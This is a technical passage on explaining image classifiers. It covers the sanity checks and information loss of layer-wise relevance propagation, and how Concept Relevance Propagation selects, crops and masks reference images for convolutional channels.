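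The main experiments of Adebayo and colleagues did not include LRP by name, but they did include the product of input and gradient, which is equivalent to LRP's epsilon rule in ReLU networks without biases. On a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. With signs included, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looks only at which pixels are bright could thus mistake a map of a random network for an explanation, though checking the signs would reveal the error.

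Other rules did worse. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows LRP maps for VGG-16 in which the structure of a bird is still visible after several blocks have been randomised. Sixt and colleagues tested many rules and found that maps from z-plus, and from alpha-beta with its common settings, barely changed when they randomised convolutional layers.

### How later layers lose their influence

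Sixt and colleagues traced this behaviour to the z-plus rule, which never assigns a negative share of relevance. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance it receives by a matrix of non-negative numbers. Repeated multiplication by such matrices removes the differences between starting points.

In this example, each layer has two neurons. The first upper neuron sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 0.3 to the second. The second upper neuron sends 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The table shows two backward passes through identical layers, one starting with all the relevance at the first neuron and the other with all of it at the second.

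| Layers passed | Starting from the first neuron | Starting from the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size. After enough layers, the relevance has the same pattern wherever it started, and the layers near the output can change only its overall strength. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector.

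Negative shares can prevent this. If each upper neuron sent a share of 2 to its own counterpart and −1 to the other, the difference would triple at every layer. Small differences would grow too, which adds noise. CRP's usual combination of rules reflects this trade-off. Achtibat and colleagues avoid the epsilon rule in the convolutional layers because it can produce noisy maps in deep networks, and use z-plus instead because it gives cleaner ones.

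To measure the loss in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at the final layer with two random vectors, passed both down and compared their directions. They used 200 images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. For almost all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors did not converge under the basic LRP rule or DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those on a reference image. They did converge under alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1, despite its negative shares. With α = 5 and β = 4, they converged less strongly on VGG-16.

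Explanations for different classes can be almost identical. Sixt and colleagues used z-plus throughout VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the total difference between them was less than 0.0004. Sixt and colleagues suggest that such failures went unnoticed partly because most images in standard datasets show a single object. A map that marks that object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain.

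They also tested a combination of rules close to CRP's, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta or z-plus in the convolutional ones. Randomising VGG-16 changed these maps mainly by making some areas of the image stronger or weaker, while the fine detail within each area stayed much the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not prevent the loss across the whole image.

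### The case against ranking methods by randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include developers of both LRP and CRP, defended LRP against the randomisation results in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). On 1,000 ImageNet images, they first blurred the 30 image regions that scored highest in each map and measured how far the prediction fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, the product of input and gradient, and Integrated Gradients, although these three gradient methods had looked better under randomisation.

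Noise explains part of the conflict. Many randomisation studies compare maps with the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. Two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would do very well on these tests. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be an artefact.

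Binder and colleagues also argue that a good explanation should change only partly when the top layers of a network are randomised, because much of the network's behaviour stays the same. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output. Strongly active channels also tend to keep their influence. They prove that if one of two equally large groups of channels is at least ten times as active as the other, random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution to a neuron at most about 3% of the time. When they randomised everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, the LRP maps still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still left water and grass unmarked.

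Shortcut connections preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the scores of the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with their original values, because most of the signal went around that layer. The LRP relevance that passed through the random weights changed a lot, but the larger part that took the shortcut hardly changed. A completely different map would have misrepresented the network.

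*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the choice of images also matters. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared networks trained to label either object with a random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for the random network. This test gave no reason to prefer either method, although Guided Backpropagation had failed the original check.

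Binder and colleagues accept that a map is a bad explanation if it never changes with the network's weights. They reject only the idea that, among methods whose maps do change, a larger change is better. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't address the information-loss argument. Sixt and colleagues got maps for a cat and a dog from an intact network that differed by less than 0.0004. Shared activations can explain some resemblance between such maps, but hardly one this close.

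Binder and colleagues admit that the blurring test feeds the network unnatural images and that the result depends on what replaces the hidden regions. One remedy is to retrain the network on the altered images. Sixt and colleagues point out that in an earlier study that used retraining, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than a random choice of pixels. How a method ranks for faithfulness can therefore depend heavily on the test.

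### Channel scores and pixel maps

Whether these objections affect CRP depends on which layers the relevance has passed through. With the rules that Achtibat and colleagues used for VGG-16 and ResNets, the information-loss argument applies as follows.

| Result | Rules applied on the way down | Exposure to information loss |
|---|---|---|
| Channel scores in VGG-16's last convolutional layer | Epsilon | None from z-plus |
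| Channel scores in VGG-16's earlier layers | Epsilon, then z-plus | Increases with distance from the last convolutional layer |
| Channel scores inside a ResNet | Epsilon in one layer, then z-plus | Increases with distance from the output |
| Pixel maps in either network | As above, with the flat rule in the first layer | Greatest |

The most detailed removal result comes from the first row, so it isn't evidence for the others. The channels in the Northern Flicker example are in the middle of a ResNet, and their scores had already passed through many layers with z-plus. The removal test on the ResNet34 layer with 52% of the relevance is better evidence for scores like these, because that layer is in the same position. But the test shows only that removing channels from this layer damages the prediction, which is little evidence about whether their exact order is right.

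When a conditional heat map starts from the channel's own activation, the layers above that channel play no part in it, so randomising them can't and shouldn't change the map. The map should still depend on which channel the analyst chose, and it may not. If z-plus erases differences between starting points, two channels that are active at the same position could produce similar pixel patterns although they detect different things. Position should survive better than detail, because each channel's map starts from the places where that channel was active. The maps for the channel that detects orange and red pick out a sensible feature, but a stricter test would compare the maps of many channels at the same position and check whether hiding the marked pixels lowers the chosen channel's activation more than that of neighbouring channels. Errors in the pixel map would also affect reference images,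 because the mask that determines what a viewer sees comes from that map.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that rules such as z-plus partly reconstruct the input. This helps explain why a map can do well in tests that hide pixels yet hardly change when the network's weights change. A ReLU neuron is active only if its weights point broadly in the same direction as the input. During the backward pass, an ordinary gradient adds some of these weight vectors and subtracts others. If a rule drops the negative terms, only vectors that point broadly towards the input remain. Their components perpendicular to the input largely cancel, so the sum resembles the input.

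This works with random weights too. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough neurons, the result is approximately a scaled copy of the input. The proof leaves out biases, and trained networks are much deeper, so it describes a tendency and doesn't predict any particular map. They conclude that such a map shows which information from the input the network used, and shouldn't be read as a score for each pixel. On this view, a conditional map may still show roughly what reached a channel, but small differences in brightness between its pixels mean little.

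According to *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, relevance propagation shows how the output is shared among the inputs, but not how the output would respond if they changed. A blurring test measures only that response. A map may do well on it just by marking the main object, even if it doesn't separate one class from another. Tests on images with two objects, or with a randomly chosen class as in the study by Sixt and colleagues, are better at detecting this failure.

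For vision transformers, the evidence is less direct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the randomisation check on HiT, a transformer designed for patch-level interpretability, and found that its maps changed a lot. The comparison ignored signs, which usually makes maps look more alike, so the drop in similarity is more convincing. But these were HiT's own maps, so the result doesn't carry over to LRP on an ordinary transformer.

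Kim and colleagues report that, on VGG16, ResNet50 and vision transformers, their framework is more faithful and robust than the methods they compared it with. On transformers, the framework gets its pixel evidence from AttnLRP, so its success there is partly evidence for LRP. The proof by Sixt and colleagues does not cover AttnLRP, whose softmax rule produces negative as well as positive relevance. That removes one reason to distrust AttnLRP, but it doesn't establish that the scores of individual components are right. Kim and colleagues' test of links between layers, which favoured Integrated Gradients, is closer to the test CRP needs than the original channel-removal experiment, because it compared several methods while the original tried only one ranking and its reverse.

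## Choosing reference images by activation or by relevance

A person names a channel from its few top-ranked reference images, often eight, so the choice of ranking score can change the name.

### Four ranking scores

A channel in a convolutional layer has a value at each position of its grid, but ranking images requires a single number per image. Achtibat and colleagues use either the sum or the maximum of either the activations or the relevances, which gives four scores. In the formulas below, aᵢ(x) is the channel's activation at position i for image x, Rᵢ(x; θ) is its relevance there, and θ stands for the conditions on the backward pass, usually the class output where the pass starts.

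| Ranking | Score of image x | What puts an image near the top |
|---|---|---|
| ActMax, sum | Σᵢ aᵢ(x) | The channel is active over a large area |
| ActMax, maximum | maxᵢ aᵢ(x) | The channel is very active at one position |
| RelMax, sum | Σᵢ Rᵢ(x; θ) | The channel as a whole adds a lot to the chosen output |
| RelMax, maximum | maxᵢ Rᵢ(x; θ) | One position of the channel adds a lot to the chosen output |

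Suppose a channel has a grid of 14 by 14 positions. Image P activates it at only one position, with a value of 9, and image Q activates it at fifty positions, with a value of 1 at each. Ranking by the sum of activations puts Q first, with 50 against 9, while ranking by the maximum puts P first, with 9 against 1. Sums suit textures that cover much of a photograph, and maxima suit small objects that appear once.

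Values taken before the ReLU can be negative, and many small negative values can outweigh a strong match in the sum. If the other 195 positions in P each had a value of −0.1, the sum would drop from 9 to −10.5, and the image would fall far down the ranking. Setting negative values to zero before adding avoids this. Positive and negative relevances also cancel in a sum, but that sum has a clear meaning: it is the channel's net contribution to the class score.

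Chen, Bei and Rudin compared scores and found that sums worked better for simple features and maxima for more abstract ones. As a compromise, they proposed taking the maximum within small neighbourhoods and adding up the results. Achtibat and colleagues reply that the plain maximum is also usable, since cropping and heat maps can locate a small feature afterwards.

### When a strong activation has no effect downstream

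In the earlier example, a unit subtracts one feature from another and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output is 0 for image A, where x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 6, and 2 for image B, where x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. ActMax for x₁ picks A because x₁ is larger there, even though the unit's output is 0.

For RelMax, let R be the relevance of the output. If the output is positive, LRP's basic rule gives

R₁ = x₁ / (x₁ − x₂) · R and R₂ = −x₂ / (x₁ − x₂) · R

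If the output is zero, both features get zero relevance. For image B, where R = 2, x₁ has a relevance of 3 and x₂ has −1, so RelMax for x₁ picks B.

A third image, C, shows that the result also depends on the LRP rule. In this image, the features have values of 4.9 and 4.8, so the output is only 0.1. The table assumes that the output's relevance equals its activation.

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Relevance of x₁, basic rule | Relevance of x₂, basic rule | Relevance of x₁, z-plus | Relevance of x₂, z-plus |
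|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.9 | −4.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

Under the basic rule, the relevance of x₁ equals its activation whenever the unit is on. RelMax is then little more than ActMax restricted to images on which the unit is on, and it ranks C first although C produces almost no output. Under z-plus, the relevance of x₁ equals the output's relevance, so B comes first. Achtibat and colleagues use z-plus in most convolutional layers, which avoids the problem with C. Because the ranking depends on the rule, two analysts with the same network and photographs can get different reference images if they choose different rules.

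The inhibiting feature x₂ is harder to illustrate. Under the basic rule, its relevance is 0 on A and negative on the other two images (−1 and −4.8), so RelMax would select A, where x₂ has no relevance. To see where x₂ reduced the output, the analyst would have to sort from the lowest relevance upwards. Under z-plus, even this would fail, because x₂ gets zero relevance on all three images.

The zero relevance of x₂ on image A is also misleading. Without x₂, the unit would have output 5, so x₂ had a large effect by keeping the unit off. LRP divides up only the output a unit produced, so it had nothing to assign to x₂. If a channel matters mainly because it suppresses other units, its RelMax images can therefore leave out the cases where it has the most effect. ActMax would find A, but the image alone wouldn't show that x₂ had suppressed anything.

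### Channels for which the two rankings differ

The ten classes that most activate channel 350 in VGG-16's second-to-last convolutional layer, on average, are eight kinds of vehicle, such as ambulances, fire engines and minibuses, plus bananas and artichokes. The images that activate it most show brightly coloured cars and coarsely patterned fruit and vegetables. Ranking by relevance instead puts alligator, limousine and crocodile first among the classes, and most of the images are grey. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the channel responds to cars and coarse patterns, and that the network uses the pattern detector mainly for reptile scales. Bananas and artichokes have a similar structure to the scales, but much stronger colours.

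They support this reading with two photographs. On the alligator at the top of the relevance ranking, channel 350 is the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. On the ambulance at the top of the activation ranking, it ranks 27th, with 0.8%. They conclude that the channel made no significant contribution to recognising the ambulance, which is slightly overstated. The layer has 512 channels, so 0.8% is about four times the average share of 0.2%. They also cite their channel-removal experiment, but it covered other layers and didn't test this channel on this photograph.

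Channels 55 and 38 make a better test case because they are in the first layer of a ResNet that classifies birds, where weights apply directly to the colours of pixels. Both channels have green reference images when the images are chosen by activation, but channel 55 has yellow ones when they are chosen by relevance. Both have strong positive weights for green, but channel 38 also has strong negative weights for red, and channel 55 has them for blue. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so it activates channel 55 but not channel 38.

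Achtibat and colleagues also calculated the two channels' responses to uniformly coloured patches of 7 by 7 pixels, the size of the receptive field in this layer. Adding red to a green patch sharply reduced the activation of channel 38 but hardly affected channel 55. In a photograph with green areas and a bird with yellow feathers, both channels were strongly active on the green areas, but channel 55's relevance was highest on the feathers.

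This evidence is stronger than the two photographs for channel 350 because the weights and the colour patches don't depend on LRP. They confirm that RelMax found a real difference that the ActMax images didn't show. They also show that pure green activates channel 55 at least as strongly as yellow does, so someone who had seen only the yellow RelMax images would be surprised to find the channel active on leaves.

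For some channels, the choice between sum and maximum matters as much as the choice between activation and relevance. Both channels in the following table are from upper layers of VGG-16.

| Channel | Activation, sum | Activation, maximum | Relevance, sum or maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | Sea scenes | Mostly dogs' legs with long fur | Sea scenes |
| 126 | Round shapes and orange colours | Bow ties and neckties | Bow ties and neckties |

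Achtibat and colleagues explain this by the size of the feature. Water usually covers much of a photograph, so it activates channel 323 at many positions and produces a high sum. The maximum depends on only one position, and a dog's leg can activate the channel more strongly there than the sea does. A bow tie is small, so it activates channel 126 strongly in one place and produces a high maximum. The sum is higher for images that activate the channel over a wider area.

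The average relevance per class agrees with the majority in both rows. Channel 323 is most relevant for coral reefs, electric rays, scuba divers, sea snakes and tiger sharks, and channel 126 for bow ties, neck braces, suits, military uniforms and academic robes. But channel 323 is in the last convolutional layer, where Chen, Bei and Rudin's rule would call for the maximum, and only the maximum selects images of dogs. So the depth of a layer is not a reliable guide to which score to use.

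Two more channels show that the odd images needn't be random. Channel 265 matters for thin lines such as ships' ropes and electricity pylons, and its images by maximum activation show vehicles with similar lines. Channel 245 matters for the keys of pianos and xylophones, and its images by maximum activation include dogs whose bright fur alternates between light and dark in much the same way. Achtibat and colleagues describe such images as edge cases and potentially misleading. They are misleading about what the network uses the channel for, but they accurately show what activates it, because the dog produced a higher value at one position than the xylophone did.

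### How often the rankings disagree

Achtibat and colleagues chose these channels to illustrate differences, so the cases don't show how common those differences are. The lower of the two correlations (0.111) between activation and relevance in a ResNet layer compares average values at different positions in a channel's grid, so it has little to do with the ranking of images.

The higher correlation (0.547) is across images for a single neuron, which is closer to how reference images are ranked. At that correlation, a straight-line fit from activation would account for about 30% of the variation in the neuron's relevance.

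Even with such a correlation, activation and relevance can select almost completely different reference images, because only the highest-ranked images are chosen. If both measures followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.547, the top 8 of 50,000 images by one measure would include only about 4% of the top 8 by the other. This is only a rough estimate, because real activations don't follow bell curves.

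Achtibat and colleagues measured the disagreement by computing the overlap between the sets for the channels in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, using the top 8 and the top 32 images. ActMax and RelMax agreed more when both used sums than when both used maxima, but even with sums the average overlap was below 0.3. If that figure is a fraction of the set, sets of eight shared fewer than three images on average. This is still far above chance, since two random sets of eight from 50,000 images would share an image about once in 800 attempts.

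Two sets of reference images can show the same thing even when their overlap is low. Many photographs contain a patch of red stripes, so for an early channel that detects red stripes, the two sets can consist of entirely different photographs that all show them. The overlap is more informative in later layers. Few photographs contain a trumpet, so if both sets show trumpets, they should share some images. Achtibat and colleagues also regard the measure as an approximation.

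### Selecting images for one class

RelMax needs an output to start the backward pass from. If the analyst doesn't choose one, Achtibat and colleagues use each image's own label, so the top eight images may come from eight different classes, which can make their common feature hard to see. They therefore also rank images with the class fixed. They average the channel's relevance within each class to find the classes for which it is most relevant, then rank the images separately by the channel's relevance for each of those classes.

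For channel 457 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the mixed set already suggested the colour red. The reference images for the three leading classes, strawberry, ambulance and hen, showed red berries, red stripes and the red growths on hens' heads. For channel 209 in the same layer, the leading classes were thimble, chain mail and limpkin, a speckled wading bird, and all three sets contained regular patterns of dots. Each set shows one type of object, so the viewer can look for what three types have in common, which is easier than comparing eight unrelated photographs.

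The separate sets can also show that one feature has several uses. In a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, one channel responded to thin lines, which were the narrow legs of trousers or the handles of bags.

An analyst can also restrict ActMax to one class by keeping only the images with that label, but this assumes that the channel was responding to the labelled object. A red channel may be active on a photograph of a hen because of a red tractor in the background. Its relevance for "hen" would be low if later layers don't connect tractors with hens. A channel can even count against the labelled class, as the keyboard channel did on the photograph of a remote control. Class-conditional RelMax doesn't need labels, because the backward pass can start from "hen" on any photograph.

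How specific these sets are to a class depends on the layer. Channels 457 and 209 are in the last convolutional layer, where relevance has not yet passed through the z-plus rule. In earlier layers, z-plus weakens the influence of the starting class, so the sets may make the network's use of a channel look more similar across related classes than it is.

RelMax also tends to select images that the network classifies with confidence, because the backward pass starts from the class score and every later relevance is proportional to it. Suppose a channel has 5% of the relevance on an image with a class score of 20, and 10% on an image with a score of 8. If none of the relevance is lost or negative, the channel's relevance is 1 on the first image and 0.8 on the second. RelMax ranks the first image higher, although the channel was twice as important, relative to the others, on the second.

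Achtibat and colleagues consider this preference useful because it filters out images the network hardly recognises. It is less useful for investigating mistakes, since images on which a channel contributed to an uncertain or wrong answer are unlikely to rank highly.

Alternatively, the analyst can divide each channel's relevance by the sum of the absolute relevances in its layer, which leaves only the channel's share. The researchers recommend this when the analyst adds images from outside the training data, which would otherwise rarely appear because the network gives them low scores. When they tried it on the bird classifier with general photographs mixed in, more of those photographs reached the top of the ranking. But normalisation also means that low scores no longer filter images out. If the analyst then asks about the class "hen" without using labels, an image with a score near zero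 for "hen" can rank as high as a clear photograph of one.

### Computing cost

ActMax requires one forward pass per image, and RelMax adds a backward pass. One run scores every channel, so the running time grows with the number of images but hardly at all with the number of channels. Achtibat and colleagues ranked 50,000 images for all 4,224 channels in the 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16. On two graphics cards from the late 2010s, this took 27 minutes (GeForce GTX 1080 Ti) and 21 minutes (Titan RTX), or roughly 25 to 32 milliseconds per image.

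The analyst needs to do this only once for each network and dataset, and can split the images among several cards. Preparing the masked versions took another 28 to 50 minutes. After that, finding the most relevant channels for a new photograph and drawing their heat maps take less than a second.

Class-conditional sets take almost no extra computation if each photograph is used only for its own label, because the run already includes that backward pass. Ranking every photograph for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would require 1,000 backward passes per image and could take up to two weeks on the Titan RTX, so it makes sense to begin with the few classes that rely most on the channel.

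### Does relevance select better images?

Achtibat and colleagues conclude that RelMax gives more robust reference images than ActMax because, in VGG-16, the sets chosen by sum and by maximum overlapped more for relevance than for activation. This helps in practice, since nobody knows the size of a feature before seeing the images, and a wrong guess changes the set less with RelMax. But the overlap doesn't show that the images represent the channel correctly, because sorting the photographs by file name would also produce the same set every time, with no information about the channel.

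Some of the stability may also come from the class score. Both the sum and the maximum of relevance are proportional to it, so a photograph with a very high score moves up in both rankings regardless of how the channel's relevance is spread over the grid. The sum and maximum of activation share no such factor. Repeating the comparison with normalised relevance would show how much of the advantage remains.

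The comparison between the alligator and the ambulance is also circular. RelMax selected the alligator because the channel had so much relevance there, so finding that the channel has a large share of the relevance on that photograph confirms little more than that the sorting worked. One could equally defend ActMax by pointing out that the channel is more active on the ambulance.

Ranking by relevance selects the images in the dataset on which a channel has the highest relevance under the chosen LRP rules. Achtibat and colleagues say that examples chosen this way are guaranteed to play an important role in the model's decisions, but even a channel whose relevance is tiny on all images has a top eight. Printing the channel's share of the relevance beside each image would prevent this misunderstanding.

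Switching the channel off would be an independent test. If the network uses channel 350 mainly for reptiles, the alligator's score should fall much more than the ambulance's. An experimenter could repeat this for hundreds of channels and compare the average drop on RelMax images with that on ActMax images. In the last convolutional layer, RelMax images would probably show the larger drop, because relevance there roughly predicts it. The result is harder to predict in earlier layers, where z-plus has had more influence on the relevance scores.

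Even a clear win for RelMax would show only that it finds images on which the channel matters, not that those images help people understand the channel better. The user study by Achtibat and colleagues doesn't settle whether they do, because it compared the combination of CRP and RelMax against ordinary heat maps and had no group that saw CRP with ActMax images.

Which images are better also depends on the purpose. Achtibat and colleagues call what ActMax measures "stimulation" and what RelMax measures "utility". RelMax is the natural choice for explaining why a classifier recognised an alligator. ActMax is more useful for predicting what else could activate the same channel, because RelMax leaves out images on which the channel was active but later layers did not use it.

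Retraining can also affect the two sets differently. A channel's activation depends only on the layers up to that channel, so if an engineer keeps those layers and retrains the later ones for a new task, the ActMax images remain valid. The RelMax images may not, because the retrained layers can use the channel for something else. For example, the grey reptiles of channel 350 would be of little use in explaining a network retrained to tell vehicles apart.

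### Combining activation and relevance

Two methods from 2025 choose their images by activation and use relevance at another stage. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* automatically labels each component based on the images that activate it most. To study a class such as "ox", it computes each component's highest relevance for that class on the test images and discards the components that stay below a small threshold. This avoids explaining components that the model doesn't use for the class, but the remaining components are still labeled by what activates them most. Channel 350, for example, could be labeled "car" even in an analysis of alligators.

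The same work tested how many images to use. For a ResNet, label quality rose steeply up to about 15 images and then levelled off. For two VGG networks, it was best with 5 images and declined steadily as more were added. The best number can depend on the network, so showing eight images is a convention.

The image-synthesis method *VITAL* ranks its reference patches by a channel's average activation over all positions. For patches of equal size, this gives the same order as ranking by the sum. *VITAL*'s relevance weighting starts from the neuron under study rather than from a class, so it adds no information about what the network uses the neuron for.

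Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both the ActMax and the RelMax images. They advise some caution with ActMax because its extreme cases may resemble adversarial examples, which produce a high activation without being typical of what the component detects. Looking at both sets takes little extra computation, because the run that computes relevance also computes the activations. If the sets have the same theme, a single description is enough. For channel 126, for example, both sets show bow ties when both use the maximum. If the sets differ, the description needs to state both what activates the component and what the model uses it for. For example, channel 55 responds to green and yellow, but the bird classifier uses it mainly for yellow.

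## Cropping and masking the relevant region

A reference image is a whole photograph, and its most striking feature may be unrelated to what the channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this misled them. The images that most activated one channel included a bird with a red spot on its head and a drilling machine with a bright blue spark, but the heat maps showed that the channel had responded to the stripes on the bird's breast and to thin, hair-like sparks beside the machine. Another channel, which detects orange and red, had a field of flowers among its top images, but in that image it responded only to some reddish pots near the bottom left corner.

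Concept Relevance Propagation crops each reference image and then masks it. Cropping removes pixels that could not have affected the channel's strongest neuron, and masking removes the remaining pixels that had little effect on it.

### Computing the crop

To crop an image, the analyst needs to know which pixels connect to the neuron with the highest activation or, when ranking by relevance, the highest relevance. Specialised software can work this out, but Achtibat and colleagues use LRP's flat rule because they are already running LRP. The rule sets every contribution zᵢⱼ to 1, so a neuron with nine inputs passes a ninth of its relevance to each. A backward pass from the chosen neuron gives a positive score to every pixel in its receptive field and zero to all others. The analyst then fits a rectangle around the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold.

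Central pixels get higher scores because they reach the neuron by more routes. With two layers of one-dimensional filters, each three pixels wide, the receptive field is five pixels wide, and its pixels receive 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9 of the relevance. A threshold of zero keeps all five pixels, while a threshold at half the maximum keeps only the middle three. More layers make the outermost shares even smaller, so a threshold above zero can produce a box smaller than the true receptive field. This box may be closer to the region that matters in practice, since Kim and colleagues note that a neuron's actual influence is concentrated in a small, roughly bell-shaped area. However, pixels outside the box may still be relevant.

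The architecture determines the size of the full receptive field. Each layer widens the field by its filter width minus one, times the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in its input. In VGG-16, every convolution is three wide, so it adds twice that distance. The pooling step between blocks is two wide, so it adds the distance once and then doubles it for the layers that follow.

| VGG-16 block | Distance between positions | Receptive field of the block's last convolution | Largest share of a 224-pixel image |
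|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two convolutions) | 1 | 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 | 0.05% |
| 2 (two) | 2 | 5 + 1 + 2 × 4 = 14 | 0.4% |
| 3 (three) | 4 | 14 + 2 + 3 × 8 = 40 | 3% |
| 4 (three) | 8 | 40 + 4 + 3 × 16 = 92 | 17% |
| 5 (three) | 16 | 92 + 8 + 3 × 32 = 196 | 77% |

Cropping is very effective in the early blocks. But in the last convolution, a neuron near the centre has a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels, so the crop removes only a narrow border. In the ResNet-34 that classifies birds, the layer with the Northern Flicker's red-spot and black-eye channels has a receptive field 227 pixels wide, which is larger than the image. For a central neuron in that layer, the crop removes nothing, and only the mask isolates the relevant region.

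Crops are smaller near the edge of the image. Convolutional networks usually surround the image with zeros, called padding, so that filters can also be centred on the outermost pixels. Part of an edge neuron's receptive field lies in this padding. In VGG-16's last convolution, a corner neuron's field contains only 106 by 106 real pixels, or 22% of the image. Averaged over all 196 positions, the crop covers about 47% of the image. Achtibat and colleagues suggest filling the missing part with a contrasting or transparent colour if the crops need to be the same size. Without this filling, a viewer could also mistake a small crop for a sign of a small feature, when the neuron was only near the edge.

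### From heat map to mask

Within the crop, the analyst smooths the channel's conditional heat map with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The analyst then blacks out every pixel whose smoothed value is below 40% of the highest value.

These settings affect how large the feature looks and sometimes whether it appears at all. For example, a heat map might contain a line one pixel wide with a value of 10 and, some distance away, a patch five pixels wide with a value of 3. For simplicity, the smoothing here is one-dimensional, with half the weight on the pixel itself and a quarter on each neighbour.

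| | Thin line | Wide patch |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value before smoothing | 10 | 3 |
| Visible width at a 40% threshold | 1 pixel | Nothing |
| Highest value after smoothing | 5 | 3 |
| Visible width at a 40% threshold | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |

Smoothing makes the line look three times as wide and makes the patch visible, whereas the viewer would otherwise see only the line. The viewer would probably name the channel differently depending on which picture they saw, though neither is wrong.

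The threshold also depends on the highest value in the map. At 40%, parts of an image with values of 10 and 5 both remain visible. If the first value rises to 13, the threshold becomes 5.2 and the second part disappears, although its own value has not changed. Because the threshold is relative, every map with some positive relevance leaves something visible, even if the channel hardly responded to the image. The sharp outline comes from the threshold and is not evidence that the channel detects a well-defined object. Showing the mask at two or three thresholds, next to the unmasked crop, would make these effects easy to notice.

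Masks also leave out anything that inhibits the channel. Channel 38 of the bird classifier responds to green and is inhibited by red. A mask can show the green area but not that the absence of red was just as necessary. If the mask's fill colour is black, the edge of a black eye is hard to see, so a different colour would suit a channel that detects dark spots.

### Enlarged activation maps

A simpler way to find the region is to enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection* to compare channels with objects, parts and materials that people had marked in the images. They placed each activation at the centre of its neuron's receptive field and filled in the pixels between these points by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, giving closer ones more weight.

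In VGG-16's last convolution, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. If only one position is active, its enlarged activation fades to zero over 16 pixels in each direction, and a 40% threshold leaves a spot about 19 pixels wide. The spot is this size whether the neuron responded to a thin wire or to a wheel that filled its receptive field. Achtibat and colleagues consider enlarged maps sensible because activations in a convolutional network tend to stay near the features that caused them, but they find the maps too blurry to mark those features precisely. A neuron in a fully connected layer has no map to enlarge, but a heat map can be computed for any neuron.

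The heat map's finer detail is not necessarily more accurate, though. It depends on the choice of LRP rules, and the randomisation experiments suggest that with z-plus some of it may reflect the image more than the channel. An enlarged activation map is blurry, but it comes directly from the forward pass without any LRP rules, so it may be the safer guide to roughly where a convolutional channel was active. Finding out which pixels caused the activation requires either a heat map or an experiment on the image.

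Methods based on activation maps also choose their thresholds differently. Bau and colleagues use one threshold per channel, set so that only 0.5% of the channel's activations over all positions and images exceed it. In a 14 by 14 grid, this is about one position per image on average. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) computes a new threshold for each map by Otsu's method. This method tries every split of the map's values into a high and a low group, and chooses the one that maximises the product of the two groups' shares of the values and the squared difference between their averages.

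Suppose a small map has the values 20, 18 and 9 and five values of 2. A threshold at 40% of the maximum keeps the first three, while Otsu's method keeps only 20 and 18. If the channel's threshold over the whole dataset is 25, the method used by Bau and colleagues keeps nothing. This shows that the channel's response was weak compared with its strongest responses across the dataset, which a threshold set separately for each image cannot show.

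A crop that isolates a feature may be too tight for a viewer to recognise it. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) crops images to the main object by averaging the activation maps of several neurons and keeping only the pixels above a threshold of 0.9. Because this leaves a small area, the method enlarges the box by 20% in both directions, then extends the shorter side to make a square. The paper reports checking the maps on the 20% of each class's images with the highest activations and warns that maps for the other images may be less reliable. This matters less for reference images, which normally have some of the highest activations, than for a new photograph in which the analyst wants to locate the same feature.

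### Missing context

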